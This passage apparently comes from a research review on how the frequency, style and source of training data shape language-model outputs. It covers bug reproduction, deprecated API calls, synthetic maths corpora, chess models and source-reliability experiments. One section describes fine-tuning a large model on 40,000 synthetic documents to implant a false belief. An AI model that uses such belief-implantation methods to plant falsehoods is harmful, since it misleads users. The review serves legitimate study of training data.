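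Exact matching could undercount fixes more than bugs if fixes can be written in more ways. Jesse and colleagues checked this by hand on 401 Codex Davinci completions that matched neither the bug nor the fix. They judged 4.7% to be fixes in different wording and 3.5% to be bugs in different wording. Applying those shares to all unmatched completions lowers the ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to about 1.75 for Codex, and from 1.30 to about 1.15 for CodeGen-16B, the model that did best. Exact matching therefore accounts for some of the gap between bugs and fixes, and for about half of it in CodeGen, though the reviewers agreed only moderately well.

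The number of copies may also matter. Some snippets appear in The Stack v2 dozens or hundreds of times, but the index shows only whether a version is present and gives no reliable count. A pair with one copy of the fix and a hundred of the bug still goes into the "both" group. StarCoder2 wrote bugs about as often in that group as when only the bug was present, as one would expect if copies of the bug often outnumber copies of the fix.

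Old copies are common. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in the Stack*, found that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 are copies with a newer version, and about 17% of those newer versions fix a bug, according to a summary by Al-Kaswan and colleagues. These figures suggest that roughly 3% of files are old copies containing a bug that someone has since fixed. But old copies can't explain why models also favour the bug when a search of the index finds neither version, unless the search missed many copies.

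The rise in bugs when only the buggy version is in the corpus may not come from copying either. Bugs in that group lasted an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to the project) before someone fixed them, compared with 4,735 for pairs with neither version in the corpus. A long-lived bug has more time to spread to other projects, but it may have survived because it looks correct, which could also lead a model to write it. Jesse and colleagues found a similar pattern in Codex, where the bugs it reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. Training two models that differ only in whether the corpus contains the bug would separate these explanations.

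Results also vary by type of bug. When the fix changes a number, the models tend to prefer whichever version was in the corpus. When the fix replaces an operator such as "<", they mostly prefer the fix, regardless of which versions were in the corpus. For one small category of bugs involving operators that act on a single value, such as "not", they prefer the bug even when only the fix was in the corpus.

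The two-to-one lead of bugs over fixes did not appear in other data. In Guo and colleagues' study, the seven models together wrote 495 exact fixes and 415 exact bugs. With close matches included, each model wrote an average of 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. GPT-4o wrote 151 exact fixes and 152 exact bugs. On a separate set of faults from 2021 to 2023, it wrote 212 exact fixes and 117 exact bugs. Guo and colleagues attribute exact copies of old bugs to memorisation, and the better result on newer faults fits that explanation. However, they did not examine training data, and the two sets may differ in ways other than age.

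### Buggy prompts

The idea that buggy prompts lead to buggier code goes back to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), in which Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Codex. They placed examples with subtle bugs before a programming problem and found that Codex solved fewer problems than after correct examples. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues saw this as a form of misalignment, since the model could write better code but matched the quality of its prompt.

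Experiments by Dinh and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues later confirmed the basic effect. Jesse and colleagues tried to steer models toward the fixes by adding a comment above the line. For Codex Davinci, this raised the number of exact fixes from 2,267 to 5,149 and lowered the ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.03.

A separate model wrote the comments after seeing the corrected line, so they could give away the answer, and this result doesn't show that tidy, well-commented code alone improves the output. When that model wrote the comments from the buggy line instead, the ratio rose by 13% to 19% in all seven PolyCoder and CodeGen models. In Codex Davinci it still fell, to about 1.57. The content of the comment clearly matters, but for Codex, having any comment at all may also have helped. In both cases the ratio changed while the training data stayed the same, so how common a known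 bug is in that data can't alone determine how often a model repeats it.

### Deprecated library calls

Deprecated functions in software libraries offer another way to test the effect of frequency. When a library's developers deprecate a function, they advise programmers to stop using it and usually name a replacement. The old call remains in old code, so a model may learn it from years of examples even after the advice changes.

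*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined 145 deprecated calls in eight Python libraries. A search of public repositories found 9,022 functions that used an old call and 19,103 that used its replacement. Old calls thus appeared in only 32% of these functions, which contradicts the idea that models use outdated calls because those calls dominate public code. Most of the training data for the seven models studied was not public, so these counts are a proxy for it. The training data may have contained a larger share of old calls because it was collected before the search.

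The researchers cut each function off just before the call and had the models continue the code. Only 9% to 23% of completions used either the old call or its replacement. Of those, 25% to 37% used the old call, close to the 32% in the repositories. But the prompts came from the same functions as the counts, so a model that always recovered the original call would score exactly 32% even if overall frequency had no effect on its output.

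The context made a far larger difference. The models produced the old call 70% to 90% of the time in functions that had originally used it, but 9% to 18% of the time in functions that had used the replacement. This is a clear case of context conditioning, since variable names and nearby calls evidently indicate which version of a library the programmer was using.

Comparing libraries is a better way to test the effect of frequency. For each library, the table shows the share of old calls in the repository search, calculated from the published counts, and the approximate range of rates at which the seven models produced old calls.

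| Library | Old calls in repositories | Old calls in model output |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | under 20% |
| Pandas | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 40–100% |

The models' rates of outdated calls are close to the repository shares for NumPy and TensorFlow. They are higher than the shares for SciPy and PyTorch and lower for scikit-learn, even though nearly half of the scikit-learn functions in the search contained an outdated call. For seaborn, Pandas and Transformers, the ranges are so wide that they would fit almost any share.

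Wang and colleagues suggest that models struggle most when a developer moves a function without changing how programmers use it, because the code around the old and new calls then looks similar and gives the model little help in choosing between them. In 2021, for example, PyTorch moved many linear algebra functions to a new module but kept their parameters the same. The explanation fits PyTorch, and it fits scikit-learn, where the code surrounding old and new calls differs more. But in seaborn the surrounding code differs most of all, and the rate of outdated calls still reaches 60%.

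Newer work shows that small code models still write outdated calls. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) took prompts from functions that used the replacement call and sampled five completions per prompt from three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the prompts on which it wrote the old call at least once, between 2,117 and 3,043 per model, so these totals don't show how often the models write outdated calls.

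Liu and colleagues then tried to stop the model from using deprecated calls with eight methods of machine unlearning, which is further training that makes chosen outputs less likely. The best overall, Gradient Difference, raises the model's loss on examples with the old call while keeping it low on other examples. It suppressed most old calls without much damage to the model's other coding abilities. Calls deprecated after the model's training data ended were much harder to remove than those deprecated earlier. Frequency is a plausible reason, since the training data probably contained few examples of the replacements for the later group, but Liu and colleagues didn't count them.

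### Calls that are new to the model

Models can often use a call that was missing from their training data when the prompt describes it, so frequency is not decisive. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 library changes from after December 2023, later than most of the models' knowledge cutoffs. Each prompt described the change and asked for code that used it. Without the full documentation, the models at least partly adopted the change 75% of the time, but only 43% of the resulting programs ran. Adding the documentation raised the share that ran to 66%.

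When models did not adopt a change, they used the old call in only 16% of cases and left out the new one in 42%. Just 45 of the 270 changes replaced a deprecated call, and 97 added something entirely new, so many of the tasks had no established older call that a model could use instead. Even so, a short description in the prompt was often enough to make a model use a call it had probably never seen, although using it correctly was harder.

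Evidence is mixed on whether models do worse when asked for newer versions of a library. Kuhar and colleagues found that accuracy falls for recent versions that the training data barely covers, according to a summary in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). But *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested models on three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, and found that GPT-5.4 did best on the newest. Working through OpenAI's Codex coding tool, GPT-5.4 passed 67% of tasks on the first attempt for version 0.43, 25% for version 1.3 and 82% for version 2.0. The researchers conclude that it often writes newer code even when the prompt asks for version 1.3. Older versions have had more time to accumulate public code, so counting examples of each version would probably not predict this. Post-training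 on recent code could explain it, but the study measured only the models' output.

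## Right and wrong answers that appear equally often

In public code, a bug and its fix differ in age, surrounding code and number of copies, so the effect of frequency is hard to isolate. A researcher who writes the whole corpus can control all of these. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equation solving and differentiation. The main corpus contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct step-by-step solution and one wrong one. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch on this corpus alone, so exactly 50% of the solutions in their training data were wrong. The main experiments used models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and later ones went up to 3.08 billion.

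In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they followed a consistent false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, on every problem of the same type. A model can learn a consistent rule and apply it to new problems, but it can't predict a random error.

### Measuring the share of probability

To see which side a model favours, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and computed the correct solution's share of the probability:

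share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

The sum runs over all the wrong solutions on the list. A model that matches frequencies gives half of the probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong solutions combined, so its share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. A share above 50% means that the model favours the correct solution more than its frequency warrants. The measure ignores any output that isn't on the list, so a model that gave 0.3 to the correct solution and 0.3 to the wrong ones combined would also score 50%.

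When wrong solutions made up half of the corpus, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the listed probability if the errors were random and 48.8% if they followed a consistent false rule. The model therefore reproduced consistent errors about as often as they appeared in the corpus, and random errors somewhat less often. A second type of corpus, in which each text gave only one solution, right or wrong, produced nearly the same shares, 59.4% and 50.1%.

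Results for smaller models are harder to interpret. On the main corpus with random errors, the share was 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. A model that has not learned the mathematics well gives a little probability to each of many wrong solutions, and this adds up. As a check, Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. The low shares therefore don't show that small models prefer errors, and they could hide a slight preference for correct answers.

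### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

Researchers usually test for such preferences by pairing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. The 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors did so in 87.4% of pairs, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

Most of it comes from wrong answers splitting their probability. Suppose a model matches frequencies perfectly and a problem has ten possible wrong answers. The correct answer gets 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.05. The correct answer then wins every comparison with a single wrong answer, so the model scores 100%, even though it gives the wrong answers together as much probability as the correct one. Using the correct answer's share of the two probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) is still about 91%. In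 the real model, the correct solution held 77.6% of the probability against one sampled error and 59.0% against all possible errors. The two pairwise figures overstate the distance from 50% by a factor of three to four.

Krestnikov showed the effect directly by training 3.5-million-parameter models on corpora with one to ten false rules for each type of problem. Each wrong solution followed one of these rules, chosen at random.

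| Number of false rules | Pairs in which the correct solution won | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 78% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 85% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 38.7% |

Adding a second rule raised the pairwise score by about 31 points and left the share unchanged. In the comparisons of buggy and fixed code, splitting probably works against the fixed version, because a bug can often be fixed in several ways.

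### Claims that did not survive

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, relied on pairwise scores and argued that models favour the set of answers that is easiest to compress, meaning the one with the shortest description. A true rule and a consistent false rule are both short, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. The pairwise scores in the table seemed to confirm this, because they rose as the description of the false rules got longer.

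In the latest version, Krestnikov withdraws the claim that the preference grows with the length of that description. A further test varied the number of constants in the false system from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the single wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible wrong answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The additional constants made it harder for the model to predict which wrong answer would appear, and that uncertainty raised the correct solution's share in the pairwise comparison.

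The paper also withdraws two other claims. The first was that models prefer consistent errors to the truth, which was based on the correct solution winning slightly fewer than half of the pairs. The false solutions turned out to be slightly shorter, which made them look more likely. The second was that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors. Compression may still explain the remaining results, but the experiments don't measure it.

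One result doesn't fit the simple contrast between random and consistent errors. In the last test, the false system with a single constant was one consistent rule, yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every size, ranging from 55.6% to 63.0%. Models evidently favor the correct solution over some consistent false rules, but the study doesn't establish which ones.

### When wrong answers are the majority

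Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with two or four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the correct solution a share of one third or one fifth. The last column of the table covers only problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share under frequency matching | Measured share | Measured share, equal lengths |
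|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The first row is slightly below the earlier 59.0% because this test used a less strictly filtered set of problems. With four errors per correct solution, wrong solutions made up 80% of the corpus but received about 64% of the probability. The correct solution's share fell by 20 points as the number of errors per correct solution rose, so frequency still matters a great deal. But the model's underweighting of random errors did not shrink. Each figure comes from only two training runs, and the paper doesn't claim that the underweighting grows.

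When errors are consistent, the model's preference closely follows the majority. The smallest model favoured the false solution on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and on 90% when 80% did. Splitting can't distort these pairwise scores because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. But the scores only count the problems on which the false solution was more likely than the correct one. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would favour the majority answer on every problem, so the scores show the direction of the effect but not that the model's probabilities match those frequencies.

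### Errors that the model can predict

Whether a model can predict the wrong answer matters more than how many wrong answers are possible. To test this, Krestnikov trained larger models on problems whose wrong answers were the correct product of two numbers plus an offset. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number determined the offset through a fixed ten-entry table. If the entry for 3 were 4, for example, the wrong answer to 7 × 13 would be 95 instead of 91. Harder versions used the last digits of two or three numbers, or all the numbers in the problem. Half of the solutions were correct, and the test problems were new to the models.

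| What determines the wrong answer | Share at 474 million parameters | Share at 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One consistent rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| Last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 54.6% |

When a fixed formula produced the wrong answers from all the numbers, the models never learned it, and the result was the same as with random errors. When the wrong answer depended on one digit, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The models therefore favored the correct answer only when they couldn't predict the wrong one.

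It is less clear that the models favor predictable errors over the truth. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got about 64% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the one-digit rule would give. Combining the two shares gives a rough breakdown of 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the rule's wrong answer and 32% for other wrong answers. A model that had fully learned the rule would put almost no probability on those other wrong answers. The correct answer's low share may therefore reflect a half-learned rule or less confidence in the correct answer, and Krestnikov leaves the question open.

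How much a model discounts random errors may also depend on its architecture. The larger models in the table use the newer Qwen3 architecture, while a model of similar size with the older GPT-2 architecture scored 51.2% against random errors. That is within the 50% to 51.3% range that the paper treats as frequency matching for this corpus.

### False names in Wikipedia articles

The same contrast is hard to test in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, replaced the names in copies of them, and trained models on an even mix of original and altered text. One version changed every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and every "France" to "Japan". The other replaced each name with a random name of the same type.

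With consistent replacements, the models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth. With random replacements, the figure was 70% to 72%. The first version of the paper presented this as further evidence of a preference for truth, but the score can't show a preference in either direction. A typical paragraph contained eight names, each with many possible replacements, so a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would favour the original in nearly every pair.

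The share measure also doesn't help when the list of wrong answers is very long. Paragraphs with one name had an average of 2,764 possible replacements. Even an 86-million-parameter model trained only on unaltered text gave the correct version just 5.6% of the total probability of the listed versions. Only the result for consistent replacements carries over to natural text.

### Usual and unusual verb constructions

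English verbs offer a natural-language test with two main options. A speaker can say "gave the books to the library" or "gave the library the books", but with "donate" only the first form sounds right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested the idea that learners come to reject the second form because they keep encountering the first one instead. They averaged surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, over each sentence, then subtracted the conventional form's average from the unconventional form's. A larger difference means a stronger preference for the conventional form.

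They also counted the two forms in Dolma, the public corpus behind the OLMo models. Its counts gave the same classification as a British reference corpus for 116 of 120 verbs. OLMo-7B's gap averaged 2.37 bits per word for verbs that took one form at least 80% of the time, 1.10 for verbs with a weaker bias, and 0.32 for verbs that appeared in both forms about equally often. In an analysis covering several model families, the conventional form's share predicted the gap well (a partial correlation of 0.72), and much better than the verb's total frequency did (0.24).

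The team fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, to test cause and effect. For ten verbs with a moderate bias, they tripled the frequency of the conventional form, made the two forms equally frequent, or tripled the frequency of the unconventional form. Each training set had 5,000 sentences, and they repeated every condition five times.

| Change in the fine-tuning data | Gap before (bits per word) | Change in gap |
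|---|---|---|
| Conventional form tripled | 0.94 | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| Unconventional form tripled | 0.93 | −0.29 |
| Control verbs, balanced data | 0.96 | +0.03 |

All three changes shifted the model's preferences in the expected direction, which is good evidence that relative frequency influences them. But tripling the conventional form had about two and a half times the effect of tripling the unconventional one. If only the ratio between the forms mattered, the two shifts should have been about equal and opposite on this logarithmic scale. Guo and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that established forms actively suppress competing ones. They accept that pretraining may explain part of it, since GPT-2 had already seen far more of the conventional forms and the new data had to offset that earlier exposure.

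Neither explanation obviously accounts for the second and third rows. For a verb that uses the conventional form 70% of the time, tripling the other form changes the ratio from 70:30 to 70:90. That should reduce the gap more than equal frequencies would, but the gap shrank less. The experiment therefore supports an effect of frequency more firmly than it supports any particular theory of the asymmetry. Since the gap is an average over all the words in a sentence, it doesn't measure how often the model would write each form.

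### Chess models that outplay their training data

The experiments described so far mostly measured probabilities, but what a model writes also depends on its temperature setting. A low temperature can remove scattered mistakes, even those the model has learned accurately. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Transcendence* with games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict the text of game records, without telling them the rules or the players' ratings. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

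The researchers then had the models play against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. With ordinary sampling, at a temperature of 1, they did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if all players contribute equally and face the same positions, a model that imitates them perfectly can't beat the best of them with ordinary sampling, because its choices, and therefore its expected result, are an average of theirs.

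Low temperature works like a majority vote. If five players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise each make a different mistake, the best move makes up 40% of the combined data and each mistake 12%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 picks the best move 40% of the time, but greedy decoding picks it every time. If all five players make the same mistake instead, that mistake makes up 60% of the data, and greedy decoding repeats it every time.

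In the real games, the gain from voting came mostly from a few positions. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.001, the model trained on the weakest players chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players' mistakes are less varied, and they found that moves in common positions were less diverse in that dataset. But they did not vary diversity while holding player strength constant. The other two models also levelled off near 1500, so a limit on how well a model of this size can play could explain this result too.

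In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. About 80% of the statements in the experts' writing were therefore false. GPT-2, fine-tuned on this writing, answered close to 20% of questions correctly with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, but more than 80% with greedy decoding. A model can therefore give mostly correct answers even when most of the statements in its training data are false, provided that the errors are scattered among different wrong answers.

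Under greedy decoding, Krestnikov's models solved more problems when the errors in their training data were random than when the errors followed a consistent false rule. At 86 million parameters, they solved 52.8% with random errors and 35.5% with the false rule. At 3.5 million, they solved 31.1% and 20.8%. Splitting the errors among many wrong answers helps the correct answer here as well, so the gap doesn't prove that the models prefer the truth. But anyone using greedy decoding still gets fewer wrong answers from the models trained with random errors.

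People often share the same misconception, which makes the most common answer less reliable. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the right answer if people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose 10% of writers know a fact and the other 90% share one false belief about it. Greedy decoding gives the false answer if everyone writes about it equally often, but the true answer if those who know the fact mention it ten times as often as the others, because true statements then outnumber false ones by 100 to 90.

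In their simulations of this situation, accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own subjects, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts. The description of the method suggests that each expert still made separate random errors, so the simulations don't directly test errors that experts share. The false rules in the mathematics corpora come closer to testing this, and the models showed almost no preference for the truth when right and wrong answers were equally frequent.

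## Conflicting facts in formal and informal text

In the mathematics corpora that Krestnikov built, right and wrong solutions were equally common and looked alike. On the web, conflicting claims often appear in very different kinds of text, and a model could treat style as a clue to reliability. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether style matters when two conflicting claims appear equally often.

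The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Five short biographies presented one version in one style, such as a newspaper report, and five presented the other version in a second style, such as a novel. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on all ten biographies of each person. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions of short test sentences, such as one giving a person's birthday. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the first style's version was more probable, so a score near 50% means style made no difference.

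| Comparison | Birth date | Average of the other four facts | All five facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6% | 56.5% | 60.7% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% | 59.5% |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
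| Social media over novel | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.2% |

Both formal styles scored higher than both informal ones, although birth dates account for much of the difference. Like Krestnikov's pairwise scores, the preference score is based on the number of wins, not their size, so the results show that style matters but not how often the model would write each version.

Plain test sentences may resemble newspaper prose more than fiction, so the result could be ordinary context conditioning. To check this, Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, and the newspaper's version still scored higher 64.8% of the time on average. The effect of the rewriting varied widely by type of fact. The score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, while the score for fields of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

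Another possible explanation is that informal texts are harder to learn from. When the researchers trained the model on one style at a time, without any conflicts, it learned facts from newspapers and scientific reports faster and with higher final accuracy. They treat this as further evidence of a preference, but the wording of the informal texts may also obscure the facts. One novel-style biography opens with "Once upon a time" and says the city of Paris gave birth to its subject. Misspellings also split familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Either problem could lower the scores of informal texts even if the model had learned nothing about their reliability.

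The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models of about the same size, tested in Chinese, scored 57.2% and 60.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data or training methods explain the variation between models, but they did not examine any pretraining corpus.

### Agreement with the rest of the data

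Li and colleagues propose that models learn which features of a text accompany claims that agree with the rest of the data, and then give more weight to new texts with those features. They call this the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. If newspapers usually agree with other sources and novels often don't, a model would learn to favour newspapers even without a separate measure of quality.

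To test the idea, the researchers invented two groups of newspaper names, A and B, that had not appeared in pretraining. They began biographies with a phrase such as "According to" and one of the names. For some people, the training data also included biographies without a named source, most of which agreed with one group. In the most uneven version, nine of these agreed with the A newspapers for every one that agreed with the B newspapers. For the people in the test, the data contained only one biography from each group and nothing to settle the conflict between them.

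When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the preference score on the test people stayed close to 50%. It rose as the support became more uneven, even though the two claims about each test person were still equally common. The model even learned a preference when both claims came from the same invented newspaper and the only clue was whether its volume number was above or below 1,000. These source labels don't make the facts harder to read, so the results are better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison of newspapers and novels.

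The researchers also tried to undo the existing preference for newspapers over novels. Adding equal support for both styles brought the score close to 50%, and adding nine biographies that supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers reversed the preference. This shows that agreement with other data can override formality, but not that agreement produced the original preference, because strong new evidence could outweigh a preference of any origin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no pretraining experiment. A direct test would be to train models from scratch on corpora in which informal text agreed with the majority.

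### Is quality just another kind of frequency?

If the hypothesis is right, the effect of apparent quality is partly an indirect effect of frequency: it depends on how often similar texts agree with the rest of the corpus, not on how often the disputed claim appears. Suppose that newspapers agree with other sources 90% of the time and social media posts 60% of the time. When the two conflict and exactly one is right, the odds in favour of the newspaper are 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 to 1. A model that matched these frequencies would give the newspaper's claim about 86% of the probability, even if each claim appeared only once.

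An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) varied this kind of reliability directly. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model, GPT-3, on conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included examples that matched one of the descriptions. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

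| Share of examples that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

At 75% reliability, the model followed TechNews more often than frequency matching would predict. This could be amplification, but greedy decoding could also turn a moderate preference into such a score. The 60% in the first row suggests that the model slightly favoured TechNews from the start, perhaps because the name suits the subject.

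Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that reliability can also affect how much a model learns from later text. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained Pythia-2.8B on definitions that linked each alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the other tag contradicted them.

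In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions, with no questions. A third of the definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a tag the model had never seen. The model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. Neither tag had any meaning before the first round, and in the second round both marked accurate definitions equally often, so the difference must come from how reliable each tag had been in the first round. The effect was small. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, and it also appeared in LLaMA-2-7B.

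A tag's record of accuracy could even outweigh direct evidence. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each tag correct only half the time, the tags stopped making a difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though other training examples about the same people contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. So the number of statements supporting a fact doesn't fully determine what a model learns, even in a corpus where a tag is informative only because of its agreement with other text.

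This account doesn't easily explain why, when the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers have no explanation for this result. It suggests that the gap between the original two tags may arise more because the model discounts the unreliable tag than because it gives extra weight to the reliable one.

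### A test in a larger model

Apparent credibility had little effect in a model ten times the size of LLaMA-2-7B. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody made no clear difference to how far the model accepted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of formality may not be the cause.

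Adding a warning to each document that its contents were false reduced models' acceptance of only the most absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Making the documents more consistent with one another and having them support the claim more directly increased acceptance much more than making them realistic did.

This experiment differs from the one by Li and colleagues because the new documents all supported the same claim. Any conflicting information came from what the model had learned earlier. Style and source may matter mainly when the training data contains rival claims with similar support, and credibility may have little effect when 40,000 documents support one side. A closer test would give a large model equal numbers of credible and less credible documents on each side of the same question.

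### Source and quality labels in pretraining

Developers can also label documents by source or quality during pretraining. Unlike upweighting, this leaves each document's share of the corpus unchanged. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured the effect with artificial biographies. Each useful fact appeared 100 times in both of two corpora, but seven eighths of the second corpus was junk biographies of people who hardly ever appeared twice. The junk cut how much useful knowledge models stored by a factor of up to 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful document reduced the loss to about a factor of two.

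Each useful fact appeared the same number of times in all three cases, so absolute count can't explain the differences. The label marked documents whose facts would appear again, which is another form of frequency. It didn't mark true documents, since all the biographies were invented.

Labels also help with ordinary web text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's website name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, the same as a standard model trained on 240 billion. Replacing the names with random strings worked equally well, so the benefit came from showing which documents came from the same website rather than from what the names meant. Gao and colleagues suggest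 that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that the grouping may help it organise what it learns, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Users could also steer the finished model by putting a site's name in the prompt. Without any worked examples, it answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly after the name of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% after the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The training data was the same in both cases, so the difference is due to context conditioning. Adding made-up site names suited to each test raised the standard model's average score by only 0.1 points.

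Evidence on quality labels is less consistent. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports faster learning from full web addresses but no noticeable benefit from quality scores or topic labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a benefit from fine-grained quality scores but not from coarse labels. With the fine-grained scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion. Providing both web addresses and quality scores gave no additional benefit, perhaps because they convey much of the same information.

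Labels can also make a model worse at working out the context on its own. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were less accurate than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden type from a short prompt, but caught up when prompts were longer. This matters for everyday use because most prompts don't come with a label.

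### Credible sources and repeated claims in prompts

Models also have to choose between conflicting claims when a search tool places several documents in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or event. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to fictional sources. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

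*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models respond more to how popular a source is than to how reliable it is. This is consistent with models weighting sources partly by how often they appear in training data, but popularity could also affect models through what people write about each source.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and gave the social media claim extra support in three ways.

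| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, credited together on a single table | 6.2 |

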